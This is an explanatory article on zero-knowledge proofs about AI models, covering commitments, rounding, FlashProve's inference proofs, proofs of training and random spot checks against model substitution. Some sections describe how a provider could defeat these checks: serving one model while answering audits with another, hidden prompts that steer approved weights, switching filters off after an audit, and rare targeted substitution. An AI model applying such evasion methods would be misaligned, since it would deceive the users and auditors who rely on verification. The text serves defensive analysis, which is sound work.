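# What cryptographic proofs about AI models do and do not establish

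## What is a cryptographic proof about an AI model?

A cryptographic proof about an AI model is data that convinces an outsider that a computation involving the model produced the result its developer reports. The outsider does not repeat the computation and, in most designs, never sees the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers can now make such proofs for claims like "this model wrote this reply", "this model scored 91% on this test" and "these weights came out of this training procedure". Researchers call the field zero-knowledge machine learning, or zkML. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews its literature from June 2017 onwards.

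Someone who queries a hosted model can't tell where the text they get back came from. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two examples of what can go wrong. A routing service might quietly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker might tamper with the text on its way to the user. Publishing the weights would let anyone rerun the model and compare the results, but many developers treat their weights as trade secrets. A cryptographic proof lets users check an answer without seeing the weights. The developer first publishes a short value derived from the weights, which fixes the model, and then proves for each answer that the fixed model produced it.

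### Statement, witness and relation

The prover, usually the model's developer, makes the proof. The verifier, who may be a customer, an auditor or a regulator, checks it. Both see the statement x, which is the exact public claim. Only the prover has the witness w, the private data that makes the claim true. The relation R(x, w) connects the statement and the witness. It is a mechanical test that returns true or false, and anyone with both x and w could run it.

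For example, the statement might be "8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers". The witness is the pair 83 and 97, and the relation checks that their product is 8,051. Revealing the pair would prove the statement, but a zero-knowledge proof does so while keeping the pair secret.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) lists three properties that audits of hidden models typically require of a proof system. Completeness means that an honest prover with a valid witness always convinces the verifier. Knowledge soundness means that a prover who convinces the verifier must hold a valid witness, except with negligible probability. (Plain soundness is weaker and requires only that no prover can get a false statement accepted, with the same exception.) Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that a valid witness exists.

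Practical systems usually also aim for succinctness, which means the proof is short and checking it takes much less work than redoing the computation. A zkSNARK is a proof that is succinct, zero-knowledge and non-interactive, so the prover can send it as a single message and anyone can check it later.

A system can have some of these properties and lack others. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a working proof system for language models. Its proofs are sound but not zero-knowledge, and the paper estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal enough to reconstruct every weight. This does no harm if the weights are already public, and Luck and colleagues note that checking then takes less computation without zero knowledge. People in the cryptocurrency world often attach the label "ZK" to proofs that are merely succinct, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues,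 2026), so the label on a product is weak evidence that the product hides anything.

Most of these "proofs" are, strictly speaking, arguments, which means they are secure only against a prover with realistic computing power. A proof in the strict sense would be secure even if the prover's computing power were unlimited. An argument's security depends on some problem that nobody knows how to solve fast enough, such as finding two inputs with the same hash (a short fingerprint of a piece of data). *Certified but Private* (2026) defines soundness to mean that no computationally bounded prover can forge a proof of an invalid statement. By Solberg's figures, in the usual idealised model of hash functions, a cheater who evaluates the hash Q times succeeds with probability at most about Q × 2⁻¹⁰³, leaving aside hash collisions. After 2⁶⁰ evaluations, roughly a billion billion, that probability is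 at most about one in nine trillion.

The remaining chance comes from how verifiers save work. The prover rewrites the whole computation as a claim about polynomials, and the verifier tests the claim at random points instead of everywhere. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so a false claim passes a test only if the test uses one of those points. With 101 possible points and degree 3, a cheater would have up to a 3 in 101 chance of passing, which is far too high. Solberg's system draws its points from a set of about 2¹²⁴.

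In an interactive protocol, the verifier picks the points while exchanging messages with the prover. A non-interactive system derives them by hashing everything the prover has produced so far, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The prover then has to fix the values before learning which points will be tested.

### Commitments

A statement about a hidden model refers to the model through a commitment. The developer feeds the weights m and a fresh random string ρ into a public algorithm and publishes the short result, C = Commit(m; ρ). The scheme is hiding if nobody can learn anything about m from C. It is binding if nobody can feasibly find different weights that, with some random string, produce the same C. Opening a commitment means revealing the m and ρ that produced it.

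Luck and colleagues propose commitments as the remedy for model switching. In their example, an insurance company passes an audit with one model and could then deploy another without its customers being able to tell. If the audit and every later proof refer to the same commitment, they all concern the same weights. For an open model, the commitment doesn't need to hide the weights. Solberg's is a plain hash value, which is tied to one set of weights and which anyone can recompute from the public copy.

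### A toy model

Suppose a model has two weights, f(x) = 3x + 5, where x is the input. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The developer wants to keep the 3 and the 5 secret.

1. The developer picks a long random string ρ and publishes C = Commit(3, 5; ρ).
2. A customer sends the input 2, and the developer answers 11.
3. The developer makes a proof of the statement "the committed model gives 11 on input 2". The public values are C, 2 and 11. The witness is 3, 5 and ρ. The relation holds for hidden values a, b and ρ exactly when Commit(a, b; ρ) = C and 2a + b = 11 modulo 101.
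4. The customer runs the checking algorithm on C, 2, 11 and the proof, and accepts.

Without the condition about C, the statement would be worthless, because for any output there is a pair of weights that produces it (for 11, a = 0 and b = 11). The random string is also needed, to hide the weights. There are only 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible pairs, so if C were a hash of the pair alone, a customer could quickly hash them all and find the one that matches.

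The example also shows why cryptographers ask for knowledge soundness. Some commitment schemes are perfectly hiding, meaning that for every pair (a, b) there is some ρ that gives the same C. With such a scheme, "there exist a, b and ρ" is true for every output from 0 to 100, so plain soundness would rule out none of them. Knowledge soundness rules out wrong outputs because the prover must know suitable values, and binding means that the prover cannot find any pair except the committed one.

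Once the customer accepts the proof, they know that the developer holds two weights behind C that give 11 on input 2, and that any later proof naming C concerns the same two weights. The answer also reduces the possible pairs of weights from 10,201 to 101 (0 and 11, 1 and 9, 2 and 7, 3 and 5, and so on). This is consistent with zero knowledge, because the customer could rule out the other pairs from the public answer without any proof. A second correct answer, 14 on input 3, would determine both weights.

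The customer still does not know:

- what the model gives on any other input. On input 3 the output is 11 + a, and as a could be anything from 0 to 100, so could the output;
- whether 11 is a good answer to the question behind the input;
- where the 3 and the 5 came from, whether careful fitting to honest data or a guess;
- whether the developer uses this model for anyone else, or ran other models the same afternoon;
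- when, and on what machine, the developer did the arithmetic.

Song (2026) makes the last point about proofs for commercial language models in *FlashProve-Next*. These proofs are about having a record of a correct computation, "not about which GPU executed what" (a GPU is the kind of chip that runs most AI models). What the proofs do establish also depends on the proof system being sound. In some designs, anyone who kept certain secret numbers from the setup could forge a proof that the committed model gives 12.

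The customer has learned only that the developer has hidden values for which this computation gives this result. A valid proof about a model with hundreds of billions of weights establishes the same kind of statement. Any further conclusion needs other evidence. Allen and colleagues make a related distinction between computational integrity, the assurance that an output is the stated program's result on the stated input, and the correctness of the input data. In their example, a system can guarantee that a weather report came from a named website, but not that it is raining in New York.

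Much therefore depends on how the designers word the statement. Solberg's statement for a language model names the weight commitment, the rules for choosing words, the prompt, the reply and a random number from the customer that helps fix the model's random choices. It also includes a rule for when a reply may stop. Without that rule, the opening of any valid reply would also count as valid, so a provider could cut replies short and still attach a valid proof.

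### From a neural network to a circuit

These proof systems work on whole numbers modulo a large prime, and their basic operations are addition and multiplication. To prove something about a neural network, a developer must first translate it into a circuit, a fixed arrangement of these operations. The circuit for the toy model computes 2a + b − 11, requires the result to be zero, and also recomputes the commitment. Peng and colleagues write the general case in the same way, as f_θ(x) − ŷ = 0, where the input x and the output ŷ are public and the weights θ are hidden. Most of a network is easy to translate because its layers mainly multiply numbers by weights and add the products, but exponentials and square roots are harder. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) explains that designers replace such functions with fixed tables of inputs and outputs, and the proof shows that each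 pair in the computation appears in the table.

The weights are fractions, so the developer also has to round them to whole numbers, a step called quantisation. Yoon and colleagues give the basic method. For whole numbers of b bits, the developer divides the largest absolute value in a block of weights by 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1 to get a scale s, then divides every weight in the block by s and rounds the result. With 8 bits and a largest value of 2.54, s is 0.02, so a weight of 0.731 becomes 37, which stands for 0.74.

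Proving the computation that AI companies ordinarily run would be more faithful. That computation uses floating point, a format that keeps a limited number of significant digits at any magnitude. Yoon and colleagues find that simulating it inside a proof could make proving more than 1,200 times slower. Solberg's more basic objection is that floating-point output is not strictly a function of the weights and the input. Results shift slightly with the order in which a chip adds numbers, and that order changes with the software and the number of requests in a batch. A tiny shift can change one word of the output, and then every later word may change. A proof of an exact result needs an exact function, so the model inside the proof is a rounded version of the one the developer trained.

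On input 40, the toy model gives 24 because 3 × 40 + 5 is 125, which leaves a remainder of 24 when divided by 101. This is harmless when everyone has agreed to work modulo 101, but a neural network is supposed to compute ordinary sums. An equation that holds only modulo the prime could let a dishonest prover alter the computation. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and a single sum inside a large language model can reach half of that, so the circuit includes checks that no quantity wraps around.

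The loss of accuracy from rounding varies considerably. On a standard test text, Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model with about 32 billion weights, has the same top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the usual version at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports accuracy on par with the standard baselines on an industry benchmark, using mostly 10-bit numbers. Rounding therefore doesn't always cause a large loss, but a proof about the rounded model applies to the original only to the extent that the two agree.

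A provider can close the gap by serving customers the rounded model itself, as Solberg intends. Song instead keeps the floating-point computation unchanged, and the proof checks random samples of it against an agreed tolerance for rounding error. This establishes a weaker statement, because the proof only limits how much of the computation may be wrong, and at the default settings that limit is one half.

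### Four kinds of statement

Peng and colleagues sort the field into verifiable inference, testing and training. Adding a fourth group for the remaining audits covers the statements that matter for AI models. Luck and colleagues show that many of these statements fit one template, in which a developer proves that hidden weights, and sometimes hidden training data, pass a yes-or-no test.

| Kind | Public | Hidden | Test |
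|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | commitment to the weights, input, output | weights | the model's output on the input equals the stated output |
| Evaluation | commitment to the weights, audit set, threshold t | weights | the share of wrong answers on the audit set is at most t |
| Training | commitments to the weights and the training data, training procedure | weights, data, random choices made in training | running the procedure on the data gives exactly these weights |
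| Other audits | commitment to the weights, the property, any data the test needs | weights, sometimes training data | the property holds, for example a fairness gap of at most t |

The audit set is the set of examples on which an auditor has the model tested. Suppose an auditor gives the toy model three examples, with correct answers 11 for input 2, 14 for input 3 and 18 for input 4. The model gets the first two right but answers 17 for the last, so the developer can prove that the error rate is at most one third without revealing either weight. The fairness gap in the table can be the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a favourable decision.

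All four have working examples. *Sable* proves inference. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes ezDPS, which lets a server prove that a committed model reaches a minimum accuracy on public datasets, and Kaizen, which proves the training of deep neural networks. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves training for language models and reuses the same circuit to audit fairness, membership (whether particular data was in the training set) and what it calls safety. Its benchmarks ran on synthetic numbers.

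In the name of a cryptographic proof about an AI model, a word like "safety" or "accuracy" means the formula in the circuit, applied to the data specified in the statement. Luck and colleagues point out that soundness holds only for that fixed statement, so a proof of 99% accuracy applies to one audit set.

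## What does a valid proof of inference or training establish?

Researchers can now prove inference for a model with hundreds of billions of weights, but so far they can prove training only for much smaller networks. At least one system presented as a proof of training proves something else.

### Proving a reply

Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for proofs of inference, on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built the prototype with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The provider commits to the weights once per model. For each request, a GPU records the whole computation, including matrix multiplications, rounding and non-linear functions, and makes a proof that these steps used the committed weights and followed the agreed rules.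 The customer can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so many of its layers contain alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router chooses among them for each token. According to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese account of the technical report, each of these layers runs one of 128 experts plus one that all tokens share, so a token uses only about 17 billion weights. FlashProve proves only the work of the experts that ran, which avoids most of the proving work. It also has to prove that the router chose correctly, because otherwise a provider could run any expert it liked. The proof hides the weights and the choice of experts but not the model's architecture.

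In the main test, each request filled a window of 1,024 tokens, and each proof checked only the output token directly after the prompt. The proof established roughly that the weights matching a given commitment, run in whole-number arithmetic, give that token the highest score after that prompt. Each part of this statement limits what the customer learns.

The team took a 4-bit version of Maverick's weights that a third party had published and converted them to integers. Sun lists the difference from ordinary floating-point arithmetic among the system's limits. If a provider served the floating-point version but proved the integer one, some of its honest replies could fail the check.

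A decoding rule turns the model's scores into a choice of token. One such rule picks the token with the highest score, but chat services often choose at random among the likely tokens instead. A proof that each token had the highest score doesn't cover a reply generated that way. Solberg's statement does allow for random choices.

A proof about one token also leaves the rest of the reply unverified, so a provider could take the first token from the expensive model and the rest from a cheap one. The test covered only one token, but a proof can cover the whole reply, because running the prompt and finished reply through the model in a single pass produces scores at every position. When the team checked every token of the reply, proving did not take measurably longer. The system described in *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also covers all the tokens generated for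 a prompt.

The window is a harder limit, because FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens for prompt and reply together, well under a thousand English words. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes early results from Attestable, a system that handles about 16,000 tokens on one GPU and also rounds the model to whole numbers. Even a proof over a long window covers only the text in its statement, so hidden instructions from the provider and requests that nobody proves have to be addressed separately.

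### What the proofs cost

On one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, FlashProve handled about 110 tokens a second by proving 24 requests together in about 223 seconds, or roughly 9 seconds each. A single request took about 58 seconds. Batching helps partly because the requests share the work of checking values against the weight commitment. The figure of 110 counts every token in the window, including the prompt. The rate falls to 39.1 a second if we count only the reply tokens that the proofs checked in the second test.

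A proof for one request is 18.78 MB, which is thousands of times the size of the text it concerns but far smaller than the 232 GB of weights. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and about 21 seconds on one. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the commitment takes 39 minutes to compute and then serves for about 16 million requests. It therefore adds negligible computing time per request. A customer downloads about 6.5 MB once and then one proof per request.

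Proving used about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The baseline was an 8-bit floating-point version of Maverick running on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. It covers only prefill, the pass in which a model processes its input. Generating a reply usually takes more GPU time per token than prefill, so the ratio would probably be lower for requests with long replies. On the same baseline, a provider that proved one request in a hundred would add about 70% to its GPU time.

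The improvement on earlier work is nevertheless very large. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only previous proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. 孙 identifies the earlier system as VerInf and adds that its proof filled 93.6 GB and took 17.7 hours to check. The comparison overstates the gain in proving speed because VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine much weaker than an H100. The difference in checking matters more, because few customers would handle a 93.6 GB proof and wait 17.7 hours to confirm one reply.

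FlashProve sends the reply first and makes the proof afterwards on other hardware. Customers don't wait for the proof, but they may act on a reply before they learn that it was false. If an attacker has taken over the server and smuggles secrets out in the replies, a failed proof will reveal the tampering only after the secrets have leaked. Anthropic presents the work as intermediate progress, and Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it.

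### What the Lean proofs cover

Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve. Claude's design choices can be hard for people to audit, Constantin explains, so the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. The theorems cover completeness, soundness and zero knowledge for the protocol as the team defined it in Lean.

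The release contains two programs for checking FlashProve's proofs. One is a slow verifier written in Lean, and the Lean theorems establish that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The other is a fast C++ verifier for daily use. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the fast one is correct, but an attacker would look for a kind of malformed proof that the tests didn't include.

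The system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that all three match. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe what the paper's readers have in mind or that a C++ program behaves in the same way. If the Lean description of Maverick left out one layer, for example, the soundness theorem would still be true, but it would be about a different model. Someone has to read the Lean statements to rule this out, and the team supplies an interactive viewer to help.

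Nobody has formally verified the program that makes the proofs. This doesn't affect soundness, which has to hold against any prover, even a malicious one, but a bug in that program could put information about the developer's secret weights into a proof. Flaws in the checking code are a more serious danger for customers, and other proof systems have had them.

### Proving a training run

A proof of training supports the statement h = Train(S), where S is the committed training data, Train is the public procedure and h is the committed model. The model's weights must match the procedure's output exactly, not just closely.

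Train has to specify everything that affects the result, including the architecture, the starting weights, the order of the examples and the number of steps. Neural networks mostly learn by gradient descent, which repeats one small calculation many times. A single such step could produce the toy model f(x) = 3x + 5. Suppose the weights start at 1 and 3, and the training example is the input 1 with the correct answer 8.

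1. In the forward pass, the model computes its answer, 1 × 1 + 3 = 4, which is 4 too low.
2. In the backward pass, the procedure works out how far each weight contributed to the error. Here the result is 4 × 1 = 4 for the first weight and 4 for the second.
3. In the update, it multiplies these numbers by a learning rate of ½ and adds them to the weights, which become 3 and 5.

A circuit for training has to check the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update in every step. If the prover could skip the last two, it could substitute any final weights.

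Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built ZkAudit, a two-stage system of this kind. In the first stage, the trainer publishes commitments to all the training examples and then orders them using a public source of random numbers, so that nobody can pick an order that steers the result. The trainer proves the gradient descent one batch at a time, starting from random weights or a public model, and publishes the proofs with a commitment to the final weights. In the second stage, a user sends an audit function F, such as a test for whether certain copyrighted works are in the training data. The trainer runs F on the same data and weights and publishes the answer with a proof.

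The training proof ties the later audit to the examples that produced these weights in the proved run. Without it, a developer could run the copyright test on a clean collection of files that had nothing to do with the model. If the proved run started from a public model, the proof doesn't cover that model's earlier training, which might have included the copyrighted works.

ZkAudit handled image classifiers and simple recommender systems, at an estimated cost that could be as low as $108 and $10 respectively. Rounding caused much of the difficulty, because each update changes a weight only slightly and coarse arithmetic can lose the change altogether. Making the numbers eight times finer raised the time to prove a training step on one image from 47.5 seconds to 328 seconds. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that the system reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against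 someone who manipulates the training data.

Proving time grows with every training step. Kaizen, which also proves full gradient descent, takes 882 seconds per step for an image network with 10.1 million weights, according to figures collected in *zkLLMPoT*. At that rate, proving ten thousand steps would take about 100 days. Maverick has roughly 40,000 times as many weights as the image network.

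### A proof of training that proves no training

*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, reports proving times of only 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. Its title describes proof of training for large language models, but it achieves these times by changing the statement to v = L(f(S)), where f is the finished model, L is a formula that scores it, and v is the resulting score. S now stands for text that an auditor has chosen for a test, instead of the training data.

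The circuit therefore contains a forward pass and a score but no backward pass, update or training data, so the proof covers none of the steps by which the model learned. A developer who had stolen the weights from a competitor could make the same proof. The statement is an evaluation in the division into inference, evaluation, training and other audits.

The evaluation in *zkLLMPoT* is well designed. The auditor fixes the scoring formula and the range of acceptable scores, then the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor chooses the text last, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. The score can also be indirect evidence about training. *zkLLMPoT* cites published results in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss (its average prediction error) on new text of that type from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor who measured such a drop could reasonably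 infer that the developer had trained the model on something similar, but not which documents or what method the developer used. The paper warns against taking its certificate as a guarantee of safety or provenance.

The proving times also need some caution because the researchers measured the main operations separately, on synthetic numbers, and added up the results. FlashProve's times come from making and checking whole proofs for a real model.

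| System | What the time covers | Model | Making the proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | a request of 1,024 tokens | 400 billion weights | 58 s alone, about 9 s in a batch of 24 | 17 s |
| VerInf | a pass over 1,000 tokens | 400 billion weights | 14.3 hours | 17.7 hours |
| *zkLLMPoT* | a test score on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 s | under 0.5 s |
| ZkAudit | one training step on one image | 3.5 million weights | 47.5 to 328 s | 0.01 s |
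| Kaizen | one training step | 10.1 million weights | 882 s | 0.13 s |

The rows use different hardware, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between inference and training is far too large for hardware to explain. A request needs one pass through the model, while a training run repeats a more complicated calculation thousands or millions of times. Even a complete proof of one run would not cover the related experiments and discarded runs.

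### What follows from an accepted proof

A valid proof of inference most clearly protects against a silent change of weights. A routing service that switches to a cheaper model can't produce valid proofs for that model's answers, except where the committed model would have given the same output. The same holds for an attacker who alters the reply, and for the lab itself if it later switches models to save money.

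A proof can also show that a developer calculated a test score correctly. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) combines proofs of a model's outputs over a whole dataset into a certificate of the model's result. If the statement being proved specifies the full dataset and the scoring rule, the developer can't report 91% when the committed weights scored 84%, or leave out the difficult examples.

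If the proof of a test score and the proof of a later reply use the same commitment C, the customer also knows that running the tested weights gives that reply. Outside evaluators currently cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves.

According to 孙, Anthropic also suggests proving unsuccessful attempts. Before releasing a software patch, a company could prove that a particular model had used at least a million tokens looking for vulnerabilities in it and had found none. At FlashProve's tested speed for reply tokens, one H100 would take about seven hours to prove a million tokens. The proof would show that the search took place and found nothing, but the patch could still contain vulnerabilities that the model missed.

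### A commitment bears no name

All of these examples assume that C is a commitment to the right model. A commitment doesn't identify whether the weights behind it are a company's flagship model, an abandoned experiment or last year's version. The proof connects the reply only to C, so someone has to establish by other means that C is a commitment to the model named on the price list.

Suppose a developer sells access to an expensive model but publishes, under that model's name, a commitment to a weaker one with the same architecture. Every reply will carry a valid proof, so customers will know that all the replies come from one set of weights, but not that the weights are the weaker model's. Сизов writes that FlashProve would resist impostors even if the impostor were the lab that made the model. That is true if the lab publishes an honest commitment and swaps the model later, but a lab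 that commits to the wrong model at the start will pass every check.

If the model is open, anyone can solve this problem by downloading the weights and recomputing the commitment, as with Solberg's plain hash. If the commitment also uses a secret random string, the provider can publish the string, since the weights are already public. Users need the same files the provider committed to. The commitment in the Maverick test was made from a converted 4-bit version, so Meta's original files would not reproduce it.

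The developer of a closed model has to publish a commitment for each model it releases. A signed list on the developer's website would be enough for a customer who trusts the developer and wants protection from routers and hackers. For someone who doubts the developer, an auditor with access to the company's systems could compute the commitment from the stored weights and confirm that the company uses the same files internally under that model's name. The audit would depend on the auditor's honesty and on what the company chose to show.

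A description can sometimes replace a model's name. If a proof shows that the weights behind C scored 91% on a particular audit set, then "the model that scored 91% on that set" describes the model accurately. A regulator that has approved C after testing may not need any other name. A proof of training also lets people describe C as the result of a certain procedure on certain data, but the data appears in the statement only as another commitment, which leaves open what that data is.

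Everyone also has to use the same list. Otherwise, a developer could give evaluators and customers different commitments under the same product name, and each group would see only valid proofs. A public, dated register would expose this as soon as both groups checked their commitments against it. The register would need a new entry whenever the developer retrained the model or changed how it rounded the weights, because either would change the weights and therefore the commitment. Approval of the old entry would not carry over to the new one.

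## Does a proof about one reply cover the deployed system?

A proof of inference covers text passing through one set of weights. In an AI service, the provider also adds its own instructions to the customer's text, picks among the model's likely words, lets the model call other programs, and screens inputs and outputs. Even if an auditor has tested all of this together, the provider can later change any part that the proven statement leaves out, and every proof will still be valid.

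In the toy model f(x) = 3x + 5, one such part can determine the answer. Suppose the service adds a secret number h to each input before running the model, much as a chat service puts hidden text in front of a question. A customer sends 2, and the provider wants to answer 12 instead of 11. It picks h = 34, so the input becomes 36, and 3 × 36 + 5 is 113, which leaves remainder 12 when divided by 101. The provider can easily find an h that gives any answer from 0 to 100. The customer therefore learns nothing about the answer from the statement "the committed model gives 12 on 2 plus a hidden number", even with knowledge soundness. To rule this out, the provider has to commit to h before the question arrives.

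### Parts of the service outside the statement

In a language model, h is the system prompt, which holds the provider's standing instructions. An instruction to reply with a particular text can make the approved weights produce almost anything. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat products, and the software developer Simon Willison, who tracks how they change between model versions, writes that no other major lab does. A published prompt can be part of the public input, but with FlashProve it then leaves less of the 1,024-token window for the question and the reply.

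Song extends the commitment to cover hidden prompts, templates and the sampling rule as well as the weights. This adds at most 400,000 values to a proof that has about 1.5 billion for a model with 0.6 billion weights. Changing the prompt takes more work because the current version must then repeat a separate proof that the whole commitment is well formed, which took about an hour on a desktop GPU for the same small model. The commitment also only fixes the prompt, so an auditor still has to read the prompt to know what instructions it contains.

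Sampling settings matter for safety. If a model gives a harmful reply once in a thousand tries, a test that always takes the top-scoring token will miss it, but a busy service will produce it every day. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, point out that a provider can attribute any token with a non-zero probability to chance. The statement therefore has to fix the source of randomness too, as Solberg's does with the customer's random number. Choosing a token takes very little computation, so Pal and colleagues expect proving this step to take little as well. The first version of Song's system leaves out sampling settings that the customer chooses.

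Tools and retrieved documents are harder to cover. If a model searches the web and summarises a page, the proof takes the page's text as given, and Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs. When the tool is itself a program, a prover can include its computation in the proof. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves a complete run of an AI agent, and reports that proving one real coding-assistant session took 99.74 seconds and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds. Text from outside would need a signature from its sender, who would have to be someone other than the provider.

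Many services also run filters, often smaller models that block dangerous requests or replies. A provider could pass an audit with its filters on and then switch them off, and its proofs about the main model would still be valid. Song suggests giving each additional model its own commitment. The provider would then have to prove the filter's computation for every request, even harmless ones, so that the customer knows the filter ran. Song's current statement accepts an empty reply if a public code indicates that an outside classifier blocked the request, but it doesn't establish that the classifier made that decision.

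When a provider fine-tunes a finished model by training it a little further, the new variant needs a new commitment, and customers can't tell from that commitment whether the change was trivial. Pal and colleagues found that a single training step on one example changed a model's scores at least 43 times as much as ordinary rounding differences did. A test for identical weights will therefore flag a harmless update as readily as a dangerous one. The provider could prove the test score again for each variant, but this would require another run over the audit set. A proof of the fine-tuning itself would have the same limits as other proofs of training.

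The largest gap is usually the requests without a proof. Proving a reply with FlashProve costs roughly 72 times as much as running the model, so few providers would do it for every reply.

### Spot checks

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave replies that were statistically incompatible with the reference weights. An auditor can look for model substitution by demanding proofs for a random sample of replies.

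Suppose the provider substitutes a share f of its replies, and the auditor checks k replies at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − f, so all of them miss with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, and the auditor catches at least one substitution with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

For f = 1% and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In general, reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/f checks, however many replies the service sends. FlashProve could make 300 proofs on one H100 in under an hour, which is a negligible cost for a large provider.

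The formula holds only if the provider can't predict which replies the auditor will check. Otherwise it can run the approved model for those replies and a cheaper one for the rest, and all 300 proofs will be valid. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for a proof only after receiving the reply. Passing as an ordinary customer is difficult, because questions from a well-known test, or hundreds of requests from a new account, would give the auditor away. Real customers could instead ask for proofs of their own replies. Either way, a missing proof has to count as a failed check, or the provider could report a technical fault whenever the auditor picked a reply from the cheaper model.

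The proof must also concern the reply that the customer already has. FlashProve's statement includes the reply, but some methods that need less computation rely on a fingerprint of the model's internal values that the provider supplies afterwards. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes how a provider could cheat by serving users from one model and answering the checks with another. The paper proposes making the provider commit to the internal values when it sends the reply.

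An auditor who checks replies at random will probably miss rare substitution with almost any practical sample size. A service that sends a billion replies could substitute ten million of them and still have a 5% chance of passing 300 checks. If it substituted only ten, aimed at one journalist or triggered by one phrase, the chance of catching it would be about three in a million. Random checks are therefore better suited to catching cheating that saves money, which has to happen often to be worthwhile. But if the provider substitutes every reply to the journalist, the journalist can catch it with a single proof request.

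All of this needs the provider's cooperation. *From Models to Services* (2026) reviews serving checks, only one of which customers can run alone. That check statistically compares replies from the service with replies from the reference weights. It detected a range of distortions with a median power of 77.4%, using an average of ten samples per prompt. When the weights are secret, customers can only compare the service's replies with its earlier ones, which may show that something changed but not what they were getting originally.

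### Cheaper protocols and weaker guarantees

Several systems from 2026 reduce the work of each check by sampling within the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes, although the proofs are somewhat larger.

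The saving weakens soundness. The security argument relies on a statistical property, namely that models that behave differently also produce clearly different intermediate values. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging these values for an image classifier and for Llama-2-7B, and all were detected. This is useful evidence about those forgeries, but ordinary soundness also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method for settings where queries are repeated or where getting caught carries a heavy penalty.

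In Song's sampled proofs, the default limit of one half would let a provider replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and always pass. Lowering the limit to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. Song argues that realistic cheating is extensive, since sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly all of the computation wrong. This argument is convincing for a provider that wants to save money, but it doesn't cover someone who wants to insert a "not" into a medical answer. Song lists small changes to the output among the things the system doesn't protect against.

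*IMMACULATE* keeps the provider's usual floating-point arithmetic. The provider commits to the model's scores as it generates a reply, and an audit measures how far they are from the scores of a full-precision run of the committed model. When set to flag fewer than one honest reply in 100,000, the audit caught at least 42% of replies from a smaller substitute model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of replies from the right model run at lower precision.

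If each check catches a bad reply only with probability d, the spot-check formula becomes 1 − (1 − fd)ᵏ. When a provider cheats on 10% of requests and every check is perfect, 29 checks give a 95% chance of catching it. If d is 1%, it takes about 3,000 checks to reach the same confidence. Guo and colleagues consider that practical for a service with billions of requests, and the routine record-keeping slows the service by at most 1%. But they assume the provider cheats on at least a tenth of requests and is not willing to spend more to serve a different model. An attacker who has taken over the server fits neither assumption. They also present the method as needing no trusted hardware, but their prototype runs the checking computation inside a protected Intel processor, so the measured overhead is not that of a cryptographic proof.

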